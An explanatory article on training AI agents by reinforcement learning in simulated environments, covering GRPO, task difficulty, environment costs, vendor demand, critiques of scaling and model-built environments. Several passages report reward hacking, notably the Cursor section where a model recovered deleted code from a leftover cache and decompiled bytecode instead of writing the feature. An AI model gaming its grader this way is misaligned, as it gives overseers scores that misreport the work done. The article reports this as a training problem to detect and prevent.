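# Will AI agents go on being trained in simulated environments, and what could replace them?

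## How AI agents are trained today

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It reads the state of some software, chooses an action such as running a command or clicking a button, reads the result and chooses again. The frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general models, teach this partly through practice. They build or buy artificial copies of software and workplaces, let a model attempt tasks there, score the attempts, and adjust the model to make the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. The copies are called simulated environments because nothing the model does in them affects anything outside them.

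Researchers disagree about whether labs will go on training agents this way. Simulated environments take labour to build and never quite match what they copy. Finished models do real work every day but never learn from most of it. Some researchers would rather train on records of real work, and others would let models learn while people use them. Still others expect that a model with a long enough memory will need no further training on the job.

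Training has three stages, and practice in environments comes late. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. Supervised fine-tuning continues this with a far smaller set of good examples, such as questions with well-written answers or the full record of an agent solving a task. In reinforcement learning, the model gets a task without a worked answer and receives a score afterwards. In *Lecture 5* of his course on training language models, Lambert repeats the computer scientist Yann LeCun's comparison of pretraining to a cake, supervised fine-tuning to the icing and reinforcement learning to the cherry. Lambert adds that, for agents, reinforcement learning may now use a larger share of computing power than the cherry implies.

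In practice, labs go back and forth between the stages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese lab DeepSeek, describes a pipeline that starts with supervised training on a few thousand worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning, another supervised round on good outputs collected from the model, and more reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also trained a variant, R1-Zero, without supervised examples. During training, its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

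When training ends, the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) stop changing. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) write in *Position* that in most real-world uses of reinforcement learning, developers train an agent, freeze its weights, and retrain it only once its performance has degraded.

### One reinforcement-learning step

A training step starts from a task, which belongs to an environment and consists of an instruction and a grader. The grader is a program, a model or a person that scores the result. In a January 2026 newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, drawing on interviews with 18 people in the trade, Barber and Denain define the environment as the actions the model can take and whatever determines their effects, such as files, settings or the state of a simulated application. The environment often comes as a container, a sealed package of software that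 a lab can start in a thousand identical copies.

The model then attempts the task through a harness, a program that turns the model's text into commands or clicks in the environment and passes the results back until the attempt is over. One complete attempt, from instruction to score, is called a rollout. The lab runs many rollouts of the same task in parallel, and they differ because the model draws its tokens at random from the probabilities it has computed. A model can overfit to a single tool protocol or format, so the recipe in *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) varies the harness during training.

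Next, the grader scores each rollout. The cleanest scores are verifiable rewards, which a machine can check, for example by running tests. DeepSeek used only rewards of this kind for mathematics and code because it had seen that learned reward models allowed reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

The last part of each step is the weight update, which makes the model slightly more likely to generate the tokens of the better rollouts and slightly less likely to generate those of the worse ones. The model is called a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next action, and the next step begins with the updated policy. In the R1-Zero run, each step covered 32 questions with 16 attempts apiece, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps. Generating the attempts takes more compute than updating the weights. For the open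 model Olmo 3, Lambert says that producing text used 5 to 14 times as much compute as training, and that the processors doing the updates were idle about three quarters of the time.

### Scoring attempts against each other

To decide which rollouts count as better, many open recipes compare attempts at the same task. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, gives every rollout an "advantage":

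advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a model attempts a task 8 times and succeeds twice, and the grader gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, for each success and (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58, for each failure. The update pushes the probability of the tokens in each attempt up if its number is positive and down if it is negative, and larger numbers produce a stronger push.

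*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that with pass/fail rewards, the advantage of a success reduces to √(failures/successes), which here is √(6/2), or about 1.73. Rare successes therefore weigh more. If only one of the eight attempts had succeeded, its advantage would have been √7, about 2.65. The extra weight is useful if the model has found a real solution to a hard problem, but harmful if it succeeded by luck, and the formula gives both the same advantage. Some researchers have proposed dropping the division by the standard deviation. According to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), questions with only a few correct attempts would then count for less, even though they may hold a valuable signal.

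The advantage is also a single number for the whole rollout. An agent may have taken two hundred actions, and basic GRPO assigns the same advantage to the decisive ones and the pointless detours. The detours' effects on training tend to cancel out only over many rollouts.

If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so the group uses compute without changing the weights. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls such groups "silent". In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University discard them and keep sampling until the batch holds only groups with mixed results. This was the last of five changes they made to a mathematics training recipe, and the AIME score rose from 42 to 50, the largest gain in the sequence.

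*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The larger the share of problems on which every attempt failed, the worse the model did on tests (r = −0.86), but a less capable model will fail more problems anyway.

Task builders therefore have to aim for a certain range of difficulty. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. The groups have to be this large because if a model solves a task 2% of the time, a group of 8 attempts will contain no success in about 85% of cases. With 64 attempts the figure falls to about 27%, and with 128 to under 8%. If the model has never been seen to solve a task, a missing file or a faulty test may have made the task impossible. One way to check is to have a person try to solve it blind.

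At the other end, one interviewee suggested retiring a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. Published recipes use similar cutoffs. Lambert reports that many keep prompts with pass rates of roughly 20 to 80%, and *ProgAgent* (2026) describes a filter that runs a strong model 8 times on each task and keeps only tasks with a pass rate above 0% and below 80%. Difficulty depends on the model, however. A task with a 0% pass rate today may become useful after more training, and a good task stops being useful once the model masters it, so a lab needs a steady supply of new ones.

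### Two environments, and the gap to the real thing

The first example is a code repository. A builder takes a version of a software project that has a known bug and puts it in a container with its tests. The model is told to fix the bug, and it can read files, run commands and edit the code. The grader then runs the tests that failed before and should now pass, along with those that passed before and should still pass. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, a November 2026 report on the trade, data vendors get some of the raw material by buying companies' private repositories, including the bugs and the engineers' fixes.

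Even these environments can be flawed. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees warned that a model may look through the project's later history and copy the fix. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* adds that when environments are built automatically without enough care, some never run the intended tests.

The second example is a copied business application. In a spreadsheet clone, the task might be to build a pivot table of revenue by region from raw data, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. In a website clone, the model receives a structured description of the page and responds with clicks and typed text. If the application keeps records, the grader can inspect them directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe, gives a tool-use rollout a reward of 1 if the server ends up in a state that meets the task's criteria and 0 otherwise. For work with no single right answer,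 such as a slide deck, vendors hire professionals to write a scoring rubric.

These copies can be very close to the original. The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025) reports that lawyers at United Airlines found a near-perfect replica of the airline's website in the summer of 2025 and sent a takedown notice. Its maker, the head of a tiny company, renamed it "Fly Unified". Other builders invent whole businesses. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces*, which summarises a report in The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer for which the data company Turing made up financial records, emails, performance reviews and office gossip.

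Agents are trained on copies because they need to repeat the same task many times. Dwarkesh Patel notes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that a thousand agents can each work in an identical container, but Amazon would detect and block them if they all practiced the same checkout on its live site.

Roboticists have long worked this way. *The Two Roles of Simulators in RL*, a 2025 essay, describes the standard method. Engineers build a "digital twin", a near one-to-one replica of the real system, train a policy in it through millions of low-cost interactions, and then deploy that policy in the real system. This is "sim-to-real" training, and the sim-to-real gap is the performance lost in the move. The term also fits software agents, which train in simulated systems before being deployed in real ones. A cloned expense system may have tidier data than the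 real one, different bugs and no colleagues who answer late. The gap is smaller for a repository in a container because the code and tests are real, but the engineer's surroundings, such as the ticket, the half-explained request and the reviewer, are often missing. The essay also warns that accurate simulators may be unattainable where human psychology is part of the system, as it is in most offices.

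### Two questions that sort the alternatives

Every way of training an agent needs records of actions. Two questions separate the proposals: who produced the actions, and where?

Training is on-policy when the data come from the current version of the model, and off-policy when they come from an older version, another model or a person. On-policy data contain the model's own mistakes, so the update can correct them, whereas an expert's record may not include the situations those mistakes lead to. In practice, the distinction is a matter of degree. DeepSeek generated 8,192 outputs at a time and split them into 16 batches, so the model had already been updated 15 times before it trained on the last batch. To train faster, many labs use rollouts from slightly older versions of the model and apply mathematical corrections for the mismatch.

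| Who produced the actions | In simulation | In the real world |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | Reinforcement learning in environments that people built, or that a model wrote or imitates | Live learning from users; self-distillation of what a session taught |
| An older version or another model | Imitation of another model's rollouts; offline reinforcement learning on stored rollouts | Imitation of, or offline reinforcement learning on, logs of earlier deployments |
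| A person | Imitation of experts who solve tasks inside a copied application | Imitation of recorded work; offline reinforcement learning where the records include outcomes |

The top left cell holds the standard method and its closest variants. A language model can write the code of an environment, or simulate the environment itself by predicting what each action would do. *ToolVerse* (2026) lists hallucinated results, inconsistency and poor tracking of what has already changed as weaknesses of the second approach. Patel's more speculative idea of "dreaming" also belongs here. A model would build a simulation of the work it had encountered on the job and practice in it.

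Live learning, to the right, updates the model's weights from real use. Cursor, a maker of programming tools, trains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit this way, using whether the programmer accepts the suggestion as the signal. Self-distillation trains a model to match the predictions it made when it had extra information, such as the history of a long session. A method's cell depends on which model acted, regardless of what does the grading. In the KAT-Coder recipe, for example, several specialist models guide a student, but the training is still on-policy because they guide it on its own rollouts.

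In the middle row, *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes supervised training of a small model on trajectories that agents produced in containers. This is imitation learning, in which the model learns to reproduce recorded actions without a reward. Offline reinforcement learning also uses a fixed set of records, but it learns from the rewards attached to them.

The approach in the bottom right cell of the table has begun to attract funding. *micro1 commits $1bn to company data for AI agents, financed by Citi* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a data vendor plans to spend that sum on companies' records within twelve months. The table has no cell for the proposal that models adapt after release through their context or a written memory, because this leaves their weights unchanged.

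### What outsiders know about the labs

The frontier labs do not publish their training mixes, so the best evidence comes from other developers. Technical reports on openly documented models, many of them Chinese, give methods and numbers. For example, *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on repository repairs in containers and on more than 150 simulated application domains. These reports show that this kind of training works at some scale, but not how OpenAI or Anthropic divide their effort. Among the large American companies, Amazon has written about its own practice in *The unseen work of building reliable AI agents*, which describes high-fidelity "gyms" where its agents rehearse the simple interactions that ordinary software requires.

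An executive at Scale AI, a data company that works for DeepMind and Meta, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that over half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. This figure covers only one vendor's orders, and the vendor has a commercial interest in the claim. *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a funding round, which shows what investors expect of simulated jobs rather than what labs do with them.

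*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes the labs as intent on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk attributes all of the improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 to training done after pretraining. Both are interpretations by analysts outside the labs.

Barber and Denain's interviews are the most direct source on the labs, since some of the 18 people worked at them, but the answers are anonymous and come from vendors as well as lab staff. One employee of an environment company estimated that requests for reinforcement learning outnumber requests for benchmarks by 10 or 20 to one. Labs also use environments to collect successful rollouts for supervised training, and a founder said that labs behind the frontier lean towards this because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Another founder thought it would be pretty hard to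 say how much of each kind of training his customers did.

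## The case that simulated environments will keep scaling

Labs that buy simulated environments are betting that a model that practises millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will pick up general problem-solving skills, including the ability to keep making progress for weeks on an open-ended task. Dwarkesh Patel (not the Dylan Patel of Kourabi and Patel), a podcaster who doubts the bet will succeed, describes it in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. People who accept the bet know that today's models learn slowly in training and stop learning after release, but they expect more training to make up for both. They point to language research, where supposedly fundamental problems went away once labs trained large models with enough compute.

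### Practice that a lab can repeat

Reinforcement learning compares attempts at the same task, and the comparison is only fair if every attempt starts from the same state. In a real company, an agent that issues a refund changes the account that the next agent will find. In a simulated copy of the company, the lab can restore the account before each attempt, and it can run many copies at once. According to Kourabi and Patel, the developer of the Chinese Kimi models has infrastructure for more than 10,000 simultaneous instances.

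Labs can also reuse website replicas for later models, and they feed logs of earlier runs into other stages of training. OpenAI bought hundreds of replicas to train and test ChatGPT Agent, its product for carrying out tasks on the web, typically for about $20,000 each. At that price, 300 replicas would be a one-time cost of $6 million.

The same reasoning applies to the trained model. Dwarkesh Patel says that models in training improve a millionth as much as a person does from the same amount of experience, a loose figure that he does not derive. The optimists he describes reply that a lab trains a model once and then serves it in billions of sessions. A $1 billion training run would add ten cents to the cost of each of 10 billion sessions. How quickly the model learns within a session is what matters to a user, and that has improved as labs have done more reinforcement learning.

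Kourabi and Patel offer some evidence that this kind of training can keep a leading lab's models improving. They write that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained base, GPT-4o, so that 18 months of progress came from training after pretraining. That training included mathematics problems and other post-training as well as simulated workplaces. If the analysts are right about the base model, though, practice with graded tasks produced much of the gain.

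### From many tasks to general skill

The boldest claim is that training agents in enough varied environments will give them skills that no single environment teaches. Its best-known advocates are the founders of Mechanize, a startup that sells environments. The company aims to simulate everything people do at their jobs, including coordinating with others and changing priorities after an interruption.

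In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare reinforcement learning with language modelling before GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Until then, developers pretrained a model and fine-tuned it separately for each task. GPT-3 was much larger and could perform a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt, often better than models tuned for that task. The founders think reinforcement learning in 2025 was still at the earlier stage, because labs trained on a narrow set of environments and performance fell quickly outside them. They predict that models trained on thousands of diverse environments will adapt to tasks they have never practised.

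Variety could plausibly help models learn general habits. A model that practises in one spreadsheet clone can score well by learning where its menus are, whereas habits such as checking a result before submitting it keep working across thousands of applications. But adding tasks does not guarantee more transfer. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but carry over less well to other abilities, and a researcher wanted tasks that build on common skills. A later section examines the evidence on transfer.

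Barnett and colleagues also estimate how much practice a "GPT-3 moment" would need. They start from DeepSeek-R1, which trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. If a person needs five minutes for each, that is 50,000 hours of work, or just under six years around the clock. R1's reinforcement-learning stage took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, and matching the pretraining budget of a frontier model would take about 6 × 10²⁶, a thousand times as many. If the lab makes the same number of attempts at each task and passes over the set equally often, it needs a thousand times as much task time, or about 6,000 years. Because nobody knows how future labs will reuse tasks, Barnett and colleagues round this to the order of 10,000 years, which they compare with the human effort behind Windows Server 2008 or the game GTA V.

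The reuse assumption matters a great deal, because a lab that could profitably attempt each task four times as often would need only a quarter of the tasks. A thousandfold increase also might not be enough. Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, points out that pretraining improved along a smooth, public trend, while reinforcement learning on checkable tasks has no comparable curve. He cites the researcher Toby Ord's estimate, pieced together from OpenAI's benchmark charts, that a gain the size of a GPT generation would take about a million times more reinforcement-learning compute. If that estimate also holds for varied environments, Mechanize's thousandfold increase falls far short. Mechanize expects variety to change the relationship between compute and performance, and Ord has too few data points to rule that out.

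### Rebuilding software that already exists

Writing 10,000 years of tasks by hand would cost too much. Pretraining didn't have this problem because the internet was already full of text. Barnett and colleagues want to use existing software as a similar ready-made source of tasks, an approach they call replication training.

The task builder picks a program, such as a command-line tool that encrypts files, and writes a detailed specification of what it does. The model uses the specification to write a program that behaves the same way. The grader checks whether the new program's behaviour matches the original's, so nobody has to judge whether the code is elegant or whether the model understood what a customer wanted. Small tools that implement obscure encryption and hashing algorithms would come first, followed by websites, professional software and games.

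The founders chose this exercise for the habits it requires. To reproduce a 10,000-line tool, a model has to read long instructions exactly, notice its earlier mistakes, and keep working through a project that might take a person a month. It gets no credit for stopping when the work only looks finished. Agents often fail in these ways even when they know the programming language well.

Replication has limits that the founders acknowledge. Good tests take a lot of engineering, and a grader can only compare the two programs on the inputs it tries, so a model that matches the original on those inputs but fails on others still gets the reward. Engineers also rarely need an exact copy of a program, except when they port software to a new system or rewrite an old one. Barnett and colleagues doubt that replication would lead to full automation. They expect it to produce agents that can build complex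 software from a precise design but may still be poor at management, or at planning outside software. They see it as a step toward whatever comes next, much as pretraining was a step toward reinforcement learning.

### What an environment costs

Most public prices come from Barber and Denain's interviews. The compute estimate comes from *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025).

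| Item | Price | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a simple website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | One interviewee |
| One task | $200 to $2,000 | Several interviewees |
| Especially complex software task | up to $20,000, rarely | Interviews |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price | Two founders |
| Compute used on one task over its lifetime | about $2,400 | Erdil and colleagues |

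An expensive application can still be economical because hundreds of tasks may share it. If a lab pays $300,000 for a copy of Slack and $1,000 for each of 300 tasks, it spends $600,000 in total, or $2,000 a task. Coding environments often hold just one task each, but preparing a repository costs relatively little.

Erdil and colleagues arrived at $2,400 by estimating how much compute a lab would spend on one task. They expected that an attempt at a frontier task would soon use 500,000 tokens. xAI was charging $15 per million output tokens for Grok 4, so each attempt would cost $7.50. With 64 attempts, the task would cost $480 per training run, or $2,400 if a lab used it in five runs. They conclude that cheap tasks are a false economy, because a lab that pays $100 for a faulty task may then waste thousands of dollars of compute training on it. In August 2025, they predicted that labs would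 be paying a few thousand dollars per task within about a year, and that they would turn from mass contracting to full-time experts.

All of these inputs can be challenged. Attempts in August 2025 averaged around 100,000 tokens, and the larger figure depends on another year of fivefold growth. The price of Grok 4 includes xAI's margin, although Erdil and colleagues argue that a lab gives up that revenue when it uses the same chips for training. They attribute the group size of 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but the R1-Zero run described earlier used 16, which would reduce the lifetime cost to $600. On the AI Alignment Forum, the commenter jsd quoted and agreed with an estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. Whoever made that estimate still thought the compute justified spending a lot on each environment. Mechanize has an interest in higher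 prices, and five months after its prediction, most of the prices in Barber and Denain's interviews were still at or below $2,000.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year, the largest reported budget. It is unclear how much the company went on to spend. At $200 to $2,000 a task, $1 billion would buy between 500,000 and 5 million tasks, not counting the cost of any applications. Barber and Denain contrast the sum with OpenAI's projected $19 billion of research and development compute in 2026. A billion dollars is small by comparison, so labs could afford far more environments if they thought these would improve their models.

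At these prices, Mechanize's 10,000 years would cost roughly $2.2 billion to $22 billion. Counted around the clock, 10,000 years is 87.6 million hours, or about 11 million eight-hour tasks. If each task instead took a person a working month of 160 hours, about 550,000 tasks would be enough, and at $3,000 each they would cost about $1.6 billion. Scaling is therefore much more affordable if someone can build and check a month-long task for a few thousand dollars. Replication training might make that possible, since the program to be replicated already exists.

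However, quality may be a tighter constraint than money. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks. One founder could easily find experts but struggled to manage them and check their work. A researcher worried about contractors having language models write their tasks. Graders need many rounds of revision before they resist reward hacking. Another researcher complained that sellers use models to produce buggy website clones that are useless for training.

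Some supporters see this as a reason for optimism. According to *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, an essay by a sceptic, they argue that labs have increased compute while training on poor environments, so results could improve a lot once labs obtain good ones. That may be true, but supporters could say the same after every disappointing run, as the essay's mocking title suggests. To test the argument, a lab would have to hold compute fixed and compare good environments with bad ones.

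### Demand in late 2026

Orders for simulated environments have kept growing and have spread from code to office work. In February 2026, Scale AI wrote that nearly half of its new data training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments. Andreessen Horowitz led a $43 million investment in Deeptune, which, according to Fortune (2026), simulates the daily work of accountants, customer support staff and engineers who run software systems. In *Investing in Deeptune*, Mascorro and Casado (2026) explain that their firm invested because the quality of environments, as well as pretraining data, now limits models that use tools.

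Four months later Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train AI, agreed to buy Deeptune. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, had already invested in the startup (Lazarus, *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, 2026). In the company's announcement, Foody argues that models pass exams but stall in real workflows because they lack experience, which they can only gain through repeated practice where the work takes place (*Mercor to acquire Deeptune*, 2026). Mercor had bought another environment builder, Sepal AI, earlier in the year (Orrick, *Mercor Acquires Sepal AI*, 2026). In November Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, about double its valuation a year before (CNA, *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round*, 2026). That valuation covers the whole business, including its network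 of experts.

Smaller companies are also investing in simulations of particular kinds of work. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) describes simulated firms with large codebases, support tickets, email and Slack threads. According to Stanciuc, Plato will use its new funding to pay professionals to rebuild their own jobs as simulations. It grades both an agent's result and how the agent reached it, to make the score harder to game. Plato also plans to have agents gather experience on real tasks, so it expects to need more than the simulations it sells.

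The most detailed evidence of demand comes from Halluminate, which simulates financial work. Its chief executive says that four of the top five closed-source American labs pay for its environments, that its annualized revenue is in the mid-eight figures, and that it is profitable (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Those are his own figures, but they describe work that customers have already received and paid for, which is better evidence of demand than a funding round.

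In August, Halluminate released a benchmark of 88 tasks in which agents carry out due diligence, the checks a buyer makes before acquiring a company. The tasks, described in *RL Environments for Financial Services*, draw on anonymised private deals, run in simulated desktops and can take hundreds of steps. In one, an agent had to revise a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes while the terms of the deal kept changing. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51% across the benchmark. Agents left out required changes, chose the wrong method or relied on outdated information. Halluminate builds training environments around such failures, so it has a commercial reason to find them, but the failures are specific and familiar from office life.

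The chief executive also estimates that his environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to keep challenging new models, which is roughly a 2.8- to 4-fold increase each year. This means steady business for vendors, but it weakens the argument that an environment is a one-time purchase for labs, since a copied website may last for years while the tasks inside it become too easy. Unless builders become more productive at a similar rate, each generation of environments will cost more than the last.

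The labs are trying to keep those costs down. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer, and probably wants enough competition to make some kinds of environment a commodity. OpenAI uses fewer vendors but spends more on data overall, and is building its own team of human experts. Google already owns Docs, Sheets and Maps, so it doesn't need to copy them. Vendors' sales therefore exclude a growing amount of work done inside the labs.

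None of this is strong evidence about the long run, because a lab that expected a better method in 2028 would still buy environments in 2026 if they improved its next model.

### Patel's dilemma

In December 2025, Dwarkesh Patel asked why labs would teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel if human-level AI were close. He argued that teaching these skills beforehand is pointless if models will soon learn on the job by themselves, and that if they won't, human-level AI is not imminent. People do not need a special training phase to rehearse every program they might ever use.

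Patel illustrates the point with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. Part of the biologist's work was looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or just looked like one. The researcher replied that this was a standard image-classification problem and that a model could easily be trained for it. Patel thought this missed what makes a human worker valuable. The laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and next week it will need some other small judgement. Building a training pipeline for each judgement would cost more than it saved, while a person can learn each one from a few corrections.

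The dilemma is aimed at people who expect human-level AI soon and also favour scaling up this kind of training. It does not imply that environments will disappear. If models remain poor at learning on the job, labs will have to keep training skills into them before deployment, perhaps for many years.

One of the two replies Patel considers is that labs need this training to produce an automated AI researcher, which would then work out how models can learn from experience. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have worked on for most of a century. He adds that an automated researcher wouldn't need a consultant's PowerPoint skills, so the labs' purchases suggest that they expect models to keep generalising poorly. That inference is weak, because customers will pay for good slides now and a lab can sell that skill while also pursuing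 automated research.

The other reply is that teaching a skill once, in training, is cheaper than teaching it again for every user. Patel agrees for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but objects that most jobs also depend on knowledge of a particular company, which a shared training run cannot supply.

A stronger reply is that practice in environments may be how a model acquires the ability to learn on the job, which Patel treats as an alternative to such practice. Mechanize's argument implies that a model which has had to find its way around thousands of unfamiliar systems may get better at finding its way around the next one. Researchers could test this by training two models, one on far more environments than the other, then freezing their weights and giving both software that neither has seen. If the extra environments taught the model to learn, the one trained on more of them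 should improve faster over a session as well as start from a higher score.

By June 2026, Patel had accepted a version of this. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, he writes that training on verifiable tasks is producing agents that can make sense of an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and recover from setbacks, which makes them competent enough to do real work and learn from it. He imagines that by the end of 2027 agents will improve mainly through such experience. On this view, simulated environments have a lasting role as a stage of training, as pretraining does.

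### Tasks that cannot be replayed

Patel's other objection starts from his view that models have improved much more slowly at using computers than at coding and mathematics. Yet results in all three are easy to check. For example, a program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item on Etsy or submitted a tax return.

He explains that a task must be repeatable as well as checkable. He calls repeatability "grindability", meaning that a lab can run many attempts in parallel against a simulator that behaves the same way each time. A code repository is grindable from the start, but a commercial website is not, because its owner will block the agents and building a substitute has until now taken a lot of labour. Companies have also become more defensive. Barber and Denain report that Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent, and Kourabi and Patel write that Google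 has tightened limits on scraping products such as Gmail, which makes them harder to copy.

Computer use fits Dwarkesh Patel's argument, but it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from the difficulty of replay, since he also mentions other causes. Models see much less high-quality material combining images and text during pretraining, and video quickly fills the context window, at around a million tokens per hour. He also doesn't measure how far computer use lags behind.

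The argument becomes stronger when he turns to starting a business, winning court cases, trading profitably or helping a candidate win an election. These activities happen in the real world, and their results may take months or years. If a campaign makes 300 decisions and narrowly loses, nobody can rerun the election with one advertisement changed. In the group comparison described earlier, a single attempt provides no signal. Other algorithms can learn from single attempts, but they still need many comparable attempts to separate good decisions from luck.

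The most direct reply is that copies will get cheaper, and Patel largely accepts this for computer use. He expects rapid progress once models can build faithful clones of Slack or Gmail themselves. Rebuilding a whole application is also excellent coding practice, so the same work would improve a model's programming and produce a new training environment. This is close to replication training, and the next section covers environments that models build. But better programming will not reveal how a jury, a competitor or a voter would respond, and a simulator that gets those responses wrong will reward the wrong behaviour.

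Builders can also simulate the parts of a job that do repeat. In its summary of The Atlantic's December 2026 report, WOWO describes an invented wrongful-death lawsuit against an assisted-living facility, with more than 100 documents, including Medicaid records and a death certificate. An agent could practise finding a contradiction in those records a thousand times, though it would never learn how a real jury would vote. Much of the work clients pay lawyers for is of this kind. Kourabi and Patel note that builders can combine copies of several products, so that a request to change a feature arrives through Slack while the agent is still writing the code.

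A builder can make a trading environment by replaying past market data. E.env's *Environments for intelligence that adapts* advertises tasks in which agents make decisions using real market data as conditions shift. Replay is reasonable for a small trader, whose orders would hardly have moved the price. But a large order would have changed what other traders did next, and the historical record cannot show how. A new business has the same problem from the start, because it exists to change what customers and competitors do. A model trading on past data may also remember from pretraining what happened in that period.

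Supporters of scaling have to rely on generalisation for whatever remains. Dwarkesh Patel says full success would mean that an agent trained only in reproducible environments would give better advice than Lyndon Johnson on winning his 1948 Senate race in Texas, or could have built SpaceX from $100 million in 2002. He sees a hint of the difficulty in a remark by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that models trained on short contexts may get worse when used with long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into it. He writes that it is an open empirical question whether spending a trillion dollars on environments instead of billions would produce such an agent.

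## Environments that models build or imitate

A faithful copy of Slack costs a lab around $300,000 because engineers build it by hand. Language models can already do some of this work, either by writing an environment's code or by simulating the environment themselves. Dwarkesh Patel's idea of dreaming would require them to do even more. These approaches save human labour, but the lab still has to find out whether practice in a model-made environment teaches the right things.

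### Deleting a feature and asking for it back

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains how the company makes tasks for its coding model by feature deletion. An agent receives a real codebase with a large set of tests and removes a feature so that the rest of the program still runs. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature, and the grader runs the tests that cover it. In a calendar program, for example, the agent might remove repeating events. The tests for repeating events would then fail, and they should pass once the model has rebuilt the feature.

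This saves some of the work of building tasks by hand, because the tests already exist and the deleted code is a known solution. A large repository can also supply many tasks, since it has many features. CLI-Gym, a method covered in the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), applies a similar idea to the command line by having agents break working systems on purpose, which creates errors for other agents to repair.

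The model came to solve most of its training problems during the run, so Cursor selected and created harder ones as training went on. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for the previous model, Composer 2, and feature deletion was one of several methods of producing them. The increase is good evidence that models can produce coding tasks in bulk, though Cursor doesn't give the total number. It is little evidence of how much those tasks improved Composer, because Cursor doesn't compare the result with a run that lacked them and also introduced a new way of giving the model feedback on individual mistakes.

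As the model got better, it also found ways to recover deleted code instead of writing it. In one case, it found a leftover cache from a Python type checker, a program that tracks what kind of data each function accepts and returns. The model worked out the cache's format and read off the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, a program's compiled form, to reconstruct a third party's programming interface. Cursor detected both cases with automated monitoring tools.

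A working engineer might well decompile an unfamiliar library, but can't recover a feature that nobody has written yet. A model rewarded for finding traces of a deleted feature is therefore practising something that new work never requires. Task builders have to remove every trace, and a better model will find the ones they missed.

### Writing whole applications

An environment for training an agent to handle bookings or refunds needs a database and tools that change it. *EnvFactory* (2026) uses three agents to build one. A search agent looks up real services and sketches an environment based on them. A code agent designs the database and writes a Python program for each tool. A test agent then checks that the tools match their descriptions, run without errors, return the expected results and change the database correctly. If a check fails, the code agent fixes the faulty part and rebuilds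 the environment.

Other pipelines differ mainly in their starting material. *AutoForge* (2025) works from the documentation of existing tools, while *Agent-World* (2026) fills its databases with material an agent gathers from the web. *Agent World Model* (2026) describes 1,000 environments written by models and notes that DeepSeek created thousands for its V3.2 model. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Meituan, also describes generating databases, tool code and tasks automatically. So developers of large models have moved beyond small trials of the method.

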